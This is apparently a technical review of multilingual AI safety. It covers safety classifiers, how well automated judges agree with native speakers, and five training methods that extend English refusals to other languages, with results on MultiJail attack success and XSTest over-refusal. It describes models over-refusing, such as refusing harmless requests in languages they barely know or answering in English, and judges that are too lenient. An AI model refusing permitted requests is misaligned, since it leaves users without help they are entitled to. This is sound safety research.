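A safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. Developers use classifiers to filter conversations, and researchers use them to score tests, as in RefusEU. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. Most were machine translations that kept the labels of their English originals, and the rest came from real conversations.

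The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for detecting harmful MultiJail prompts.

| Classifier | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 93.9 | 86.4 |

On MultiJail, MD Judge and DuoGuard score very well in English but fail in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests that this can happen because a classifier's training may never have covered the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages, even if the underlying model understands them. This applies the missing-feedback explanation to the scorer. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful prompts, so these scores barely measure false alarms.

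For safety training, a developer mostly needs to classify answers, which is harder than classifying prompts. On its own benchmark, PolyGuard scored 87.1 for harmful prompts and 74.1 for harmful answers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the scores for answers by language.

| Classifier | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Average over all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
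| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 79.3 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 in every language shown, so newer classifiers are not always better. Qwen3Guard scores almost the same across languages, so most of its remaining errors have little to do with language. In a November 2026 comparison in *PGuard* (2026), the best scores on the same benchmark were 86.9 for prompts and 79.3 for answers.

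Some of those errors may be in the labels. Kumar and colleagues had three people in each language judge 50 examples as harmful or safe. Their agreement averaged 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The majority's labels for the English text and its translation agreed at 0.94, so labels varied much more between people than between the English text and its translation.

### Agreement with native speakers

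The joint government test that the Frontier Model Forum summarised gives the clearest comparison of an automated safety judge with people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and human annotators disagreed about answers from two open models at a rate of 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Persian, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

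These rates are worse than they sound because people found most of the answers acceptable, on average 85.1% of one model's and 73.7% of the other's. A judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them only about 21% of the time, not much more than the real judge did in Japanese.

The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

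The judge agreed with people more often in Swahili than in Japanese, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the ranking. Different institutes annotated different languages, usually with few people, so some of the variation may come from how strict the annotators were.

Automated judges do worse at assessing agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later joint exercise in nine languages, in which two judges disagreed with people about safety in roughly 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe financial advice.

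Other checks are more encouraging, though most are small. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge agreed on unsafe answers with a kappa of 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese, but only 55 of the answers were in Chinese. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had bilingual speakers check 5% of the labels in IndicSafe and report a kappa of about 0.64. That figure pools 12 languages, so agreement could be much lower in one of them.

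In *AfriGuard* (2026), people agreed with more than 87% of the judge's labels. The project's own refusal detector found more refusals in ten African languages than a standard one did, perhaps because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

A judge's consistency is easier to measure than its accuracy, but it can make the judge look more or less accurate than it is. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark cultural problems in stories from five African communities. In Hausa, the judge's markings matched across repeated runs with an F1 of 0.82, but they matched the exact passages people marked with an F1 of only 0.08.

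A low kappa can also exaggerate how inconsistent a judge is between languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report an average kappa of about 0.3 across translations of the same material. However, they gave judges only correct answers, and kappa can be very low when one verdict dominates. If a judge independently said yes 90% of the time in each of two languages, its verdicts would match 82% of the time, but kappa would be zero. Voting across languages is not a dependable remedy, since *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that it sometimes did worse than a single judgement.

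Few of these studies concern safety. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 33 relevant papers in a large archive of language research, and only four used judges for safety or toxicity.

### Checks with a small sample of native speakers

A developer can learn a lot about a scorer from 200 preference pairs in each language. Half should have harmful prompts, where the refusal is better, and half harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is better. A reward model that always prefers refusals would get all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong. The 100 pairs in each half are enough to tell a good scorer from one that is nearly guessing, because a score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%, and a score of 60% has one of about 50% to 69%.

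Native speakers who label answers to check a scorer need an explicit rule for harmful prompts, just as they do when giving feedback. When Gureja and colleagues had native speakers check their translated pairs, agreement with the original labels was 80% in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 87% in Indonesian. In most disagreements, the annotator chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. After the researchers removed bad translations and discussed such cases with the annotators, agreement rose to 94–98%. Speakers should also label answers before they see the scorer's verdict.

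If the developer plans to use a threshold, it should also score the same answers in English and in the other language. The average difference between the two scores gives a first correction. Safe and unsafe answers need separate averages, because a correction that suits one group may not suit the other.

For a judge that measures unsafe answers, overall agreement is a poor test because most answers are safe. The developer should sample separately from the answers the judge flagged and those it passed. *When Safety Speaks a Language* did this with 100 of each per language and found about 94% agreement on average. If the judge flags a share *q* of all answers, and speakers find that a share *a* of the flagged answers and a share *b* of the passed ones are unsafe, the corrected rate is

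$$u = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose the judge flags 5% of a model's answers in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers then check 100 flagged answers and find 90 unsafe, and check 100 passed answers and find 4 unsafe. After correcting for the judge's errors, an estimated 8.3% of all the answers are unsafe. The judge has missed almost half of these, even though about 96% of its verdicts are correct. The estimate is rough, because 4 unsafe answers in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 1.6% to 9.8% among passed answers. The developer would get a better estimate by having the speakers spend most of their time on answers the judge passed.

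At the pay and speed assumed earlier, having three speakers label 200 answers would cost $900 per language. Using three also shows how often speakers disagree with one another. If they disagree with one another about as often as they disagree with the judge, a clearer rule will probably help more than a better judge.

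## Training methods that extend English refusals to other languages

When neither people nor automated judges can give reliable feedback in a language, a developer can try to extend a model's English refusals to that language. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 do this using few or no examples of safe answers in the target language. Most reduce unsafe answers sharply, but in languages the model barely knows, some of the reduction comes from the model replying in English or declining because it didn't understand the question.

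| Method | What it needs in the target language | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 100 translated preference pairs | Widens the preference for safe answers to match English |
| Representation consistency | Translated prompts | Makes the model represent a prompt alike in every language |
| Self-distillation | Translated prompts | Trains the model to answer as it does when it also sees the English prompt |
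| Layer swapping | General instructions, no safety examples | Combines layers from two trained copies of a model |
| Shared safety pathways | Translated prompts and safe answers | Trains under 1% of the parameters |

### Matching the English preference gap

The method in *MPO*, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, starts by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer *y_w* to an unsafe one *y_l*:

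$$g = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer. The formula divides by it because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as likely as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were about equally likely. The attack success rates were 9% in English and 57% in Swahili. The gap is only a rough guide to safety, since Chinese and Korean had similar gaps (0.36 and 0.29) but attack success rates of 22% and 50%.

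Training then pulls the gap in the target language, *g_L*, towards the original model's gap in English:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta g_L - g_{\mathrm{en}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_{\mathrm{en}} - h_{\mathrm{en}}^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

The second term keeps the model's activations on English prompts, *h*, close to their original values. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows, so a badly translated pair can keep pushing the model in the wrong direction. MPO sets a fixed target for the gap and stops widening it once it reaches that target.

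The researchers machine-translated 100 English pairs into six languages. Training on these pairs with MPO lowered Llama's rate on MultiJail in Swahili from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO lowered it only to 37.1%. However, MPO is sensitive to changes in its formula. Replacing the second term with a KL penalty raised the average rate over six languages from the untrained model's 31.9% to 42.1%, and leaving out the division by length raised it to 45.1%.

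### Making translations of a prompt look alike

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, train with DPO on 2,835 English pairs. They translate only the prompts, using GPT-4o, into nine languages, so the method needs no answers in those languages. The model processes all ten versions of each prompt. The method takes the activations at the last token of each version, passes them through a linear map and scales each result to length one. These ten vectors form the columns of a matrix.

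The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far its columns spread along perpendicular directions. If all ten vectors lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The researchers therefore add a term to the DPO loss that rewards a large σ₁ relative to the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity *c*, the singular values are √(1+*c*) and √(1−*c*). When τ is 0.2, raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.005.

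On held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, English-only DPO raised Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe answers from 6% to 7% in Swahili, from 21% to 30% in Pashto and from 12% to 17% in Kurdish. With the consistency term added, the shares were 93%, 91% and 97%. Gemma 2 9B was already above 90% in eight of the ten languages, but in Kurdish its share fell from 19% to 17% with DPO alone and rose to 95% with the consistency term.

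These gains are hard to interpret because the consistency term compares only translations of the same prompt, so it doesn't keep different prompts apart. The training prompts had drawn unsafe answers from another model, so most are probably harmful. A model could satisfy the term by treating every Pashto prompt like a harmful English one. Bu and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because they tested only harmful prompts and multiple-choice questions, and the multilingual questions don't include Pashto or Kurdish.

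One of their checks adds to the doubt. They damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, and the trained model still answered safely 96.6% of the time. They take this as a sign that safety training tolerates noise, but a model that had learned to refuse every request in these languages would also pass this check. Accuracy on the multilingual questions fell from 52.7% with clean translations to 45.8% with damaged ones.

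The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off. Applying the term to the final layer gave close to the best safety, but applying it to the middle-to-late layers preserved more ability in languages other than English.

### The model as its own teacher

Multilingual Self-Distillation, the method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, uses one model as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training keeps the teacher's parameters fixed and moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The teacher's refusals provide the training signal, so nobody has to write any.

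In the off-policy version the teacher writes the answer, and the student learns to predict it. In the on-policy version the student writes, and the teacher's predictions correct it at each token. The student can then learn how to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Both versions use the same loss for an answer of *T* tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x_L, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x_L, x_{\mathrm{en}}, C, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

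Here *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and teacher's predictions for the next token, *x_L* and *x*ₑₙ are the two versions of the prompt, and *C* is the instruction. The weight for each token, before scaling so that the weights average one, is

$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\big(1 - p_S(y_t^*)\big)$$

*H_t* is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the teacher's predictions over its *K* = 32 most likely tokens, and *y_t*\* is the most likely of these. A token therefore counts most when the teacher is confident and the student gives *y_t*\* a low probability. If the first factor is 0.9, the weight is 0.72 when the student gives the word "cannot" a probability of 20%, and 0.045 when it gives a comma 95%.

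In practice, the weights differ much less. In Qwen3 8B, they averaged 0.189 for tokens that GPT-4o marked as important for safety and 0.112 for the rest. Most of the benefit comes from the teacher's extra information. On MultiJail, Llama 3 8B's average failure rate in ten languages fell from 21.2% to 3.3% with on-policy training without weighting, and to 2.0% with weighting. When the teacher saw the English prompt but no instruction, the failure rate was 7.0%. When it saw a refusal instead, the rate was 11.6%, and the model's accuracy on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, fell from 48.2% to 18.6%.

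Llama 3's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on prompts in the same four languages had left it at 51% and 53%. The connection between Swahili and the other languages in this model therefore seems to have been strong enough, contrary to what those earlier results suggested, but the other two methods did not make use of it. They also damaged the model's Swahili, lowering its accuracy on MMMLU from 36% to 14% and 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

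The researchers report that generating answers cost nothing, compared with $1,200 for having GPT-4o write preference pairs. But the method needs a model that refuses reliably in English and good translations of the prompts, which XSafety's professional translators had already produced.

### Combining two trained copies

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tune one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions in the target language. They then build a third model from the layers of both, without further training.

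To choose between the copies, they measure how much fine-tuning changed each layer *l*, relative to the size of that layer in the original model. Dividing by the total over all layers gives each layer's share of the change:

$$n_l = \frac{\lVert \theta_l - \theta_l^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_l^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}, \qquad p_l = \frac{n_l}{\sum_k n_k}$$

For each layer, the merged model uses the version from whichever copy, safety or language, has the higher share for that layer. If the shares differ by 0.001 or less, it averages the two versions. A finer version of the method makes this choice separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

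In Korean, safety training mostly changed the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, while language training mostly changed the first and last layers. This fits the evidence that languages share concepts in the middle layers. The pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili. The size of a change is a crude measure of its importance, since a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

General fine-tuning in Korean made Llama less safe, raising its unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail from 37.8% to 57.9%. Merging lowered the rate to 12.8%, but the copy trained only on English safety examples had a slightly lower rate of 11.8%. Across Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, that copy averaged 24.2%, compared with 31.4% for the merged model. The merged model kept slightly more ability, scoring 50.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 48.7% for the safety-trained copy and 51.5% for the original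 model. Merging therefore looks most useful to a developer who already has a language-tuned model and wants to make it safer.

Qwen3 8B gained much less from English safety examples. Its average unsafe-answer rate was 41.4% before training and 41.3% after, and merging lowered it only to 38.1%.

### Training the parts that languages share

In the experiments described earlier, Miao and colleagues trained only neurons they had associated with refusal. To find these neurons, they ran 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers through the model in each language. In each layer, they kept the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the refusals, except those also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They then connected neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if altering the first changed the second. The connected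 neurons form a language's safety pathway, and the part it has in common with the English pathway is the shared pathway.

Disabling the shared pathways raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate on another translated benchmark, AdvBench-X, from 31.4% to 52.7%, while disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In Qwen3, however, disabling the shared part led to a higher attack success rate (91.7%) than disabling the whole pathway that contains it (82.7%), which is odd if the shared part is just one piece of the refusal mechanism.

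Training updates the whole English pathway, using English examples and their translations. Miao and colleagues estimate how one small step changes the safety loss in another language:

$$\Delta L_L \approx -\eta\Big(\langle \nabla L_L, \nabla L_{\mathrm{en}}\rangle + \alpha \lVert \nabla L_L\rVert^2\Big)$$

The gradients are taken only over the shared pathway, and α is the weight on examples in the other language. The first term lowers the loss only if the English gradient points in a similar direction to the other language's. The second term lowers it whenever the training data includes examples in the other language and that language's gradient isn't zero. English-only training has no such examples, so it can lower the loss only through the first term.

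How much the choice of neurons matters depends on the model. In Llama, training a random set of neurons cut the average rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 9.0%, and training the chosen set, with the same data and the same number of neurons, cut it to 5.0%. Most of Llama's reduction therefore came from the data, not the choice of neurons. In Qwen3, training a random set left the rate at 26.9%, while training the chosen set reduced it to 8.3%.

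### Results side by side

The table gives average rates on MultiJail before and after each method. The layer-swapping rows use the layer-wise version and the researchers' Gemma judge. XSTest measures refusals of harmless prompts, and the exam column gives accuracy on MMMLU or a close variant. The last column covers languages not included in the safety training. A dash means the figure is missing.

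| Method and model | Languages | Unsafe answers | XSTest refusals | Exam accuracy | Absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 31.9% → 6.0% | – | 45.4% → 44.7% | – |
| MPO, Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 11.0% → 6.8% | – | 56.0% → 55.9% | – |
| Consistency, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 17.3% → 0.7% | – | 55.2% → 52.7% | 8.1% → 0.5% |
| Consistency, Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 4.4% → 0.3% | – | 49.3% → 54.6% | 4.1% → 0.4% |
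| Self-distillation (on-policy), Llama 3 8B | 10 | 21.2% → 2.0% | – | 48.2% → 48.2% | 28.9% → 2.5% |
| Self-distillation (on-policy), Qwen3 8B | 10 | 21.7% → 10.0% | – | 64.7% → 66.8% | 27.0% → 15.2% |
| Layer swapping, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 46.0% → 31.4% | – | 37.3% → 36.0% | All four |
| Layer swapping, Qwen3 8B | 4 | 41.4% → 38.1% | – | 38.4% → 40.6% | All four |
| Shared pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 12.3% → 2.3% | 0.8% → 0.4% | – | 10.1% → 3.9% |
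| Shared pathways, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 34.9% → 4.6% | 6.4% → 4.0% | 51.9% → 51.4% | – |
| Shared pathways, Qwen3 8B | 12 | 28.1% → 8.3% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 58.9% → 59.3% | – |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the averages cover different languages and the papers use different methods to judge answers. For untrained Llama 3.1 in Swahili, *MPO* reports 37.8%, while Shin and Hwang report 55.9% with one judge and 14.7% with another. On 50 Swahili prompts, those two judges agreed with human labels only 64% and 70% of the time.

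The definition of failure matters even more. For untrained Qwen2.5 in Swahili, Bu and colleagues report a failure rate of 30.8%, while the self-distillation paper reports 99.1%. The self-distillation paper counts garbled and irrelevant answers as failures, and Bu and colleagues apparently don't.

Several of the papers also rerun rival methods and report that their own does best. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the rivals run on data chosen for the new method. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make some rivals do worse in their tests than in the original papers.

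The biggest gap in the table is over-refusal in languages other than English. XSTest is an English test, so even Miao and colleagues' low rates are little evidence of how their models handle harmless requests in Swahili. Their models also refused fewer than 1% of MMMLU questions in several languages, but exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

### Languages the model barely knows

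The Qwen models' Swahili results are the clearest test of these methods in a language that a model can hardly write. Off-policy self-distillation lowered Qwen3's failure rate in Swahili from 94.9% to 63.8%. That remaining rate consisted of 57.1 percentage points of unusable answers and only 6.7 of unsafe ones. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't turn its conclusion into a valid Swahili answer. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO left failure rates of about 95% in this model, but these probably also reflect mostly garbled text, so they are poor evidence that refusals failed to transfer.

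Exam scores don't reveal this problem because choosing an option doesn't require writing Swahili. Qwen3 answered 42.7% of the Swahili questions on MMMLU correctly right before training, well above chance. Layer swapping didn't help either. Qwen3's unsafe-answer rate in Swahili, as judged by Gemma, was 72.9% before swapping and 74.3% after, even with tens of thousands of Swahili instructions.

Representation consistency appears to work where these methods fail, but partly because the model avoids working in the user's language. Bu and colleagues report that in low-resource languages their trained model often answers in English, or blocks harmful requests because it can't clearly interpret them. In one example, the model responds to a harmful Swahili question in English, saying that the question seems to be in Swahili and asking the user to rephrase it. This reply counts as safe, and it is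 better than dangerous advice. But someone who reads only Swahili couldn't understand it, and would probably get the same reply to a harmless question, such as one about a sick child.

These methods can therefore make a model safer in a language it barely knows, but they can't make it useful there.

### Local harms

All five methods take English behaviour as the standard. *MPO* defends this by describing safety guidelines as universal principles that users everywhere must follow, and leaves differences in cultural values to future work. Using English as the standard is reasonable for requests for bomb-making instructions, but it doesn't help with a local harm such as *jeonse* fraud if the model has no English refusal to carry over. Any mistaken refusals in English, for instance of legitimate political criticism, would also spread to other languages.

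Some local harms are easier to recognise in English, though, as ADL found with Gemini and the word "Jewlike". A self-distillation teacher given both the original text and its English translation could pass on what it recognised in English, but only if the translation preserved the insult.

Representation consistency training also discourages the model from treating a prompt and its translations differently, even when it should. For example, a phrase may be harmless in English while its usual translation is a slur.

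The teacher's language doesn't have to be English. When the teacher used Chinese, Qwen3's average failure rate after off-policy self-distillation was 10.7%, compared with 9.9% when it used English. A developer with good local feedback in Indonesian could try using Indonesian refusals to train the model in Javanese and Sundanese, so that it learned from a language whose speakers had helped define the harms. The safety tests in these five papers use prompts translated from English, so they don't show how well this would work.
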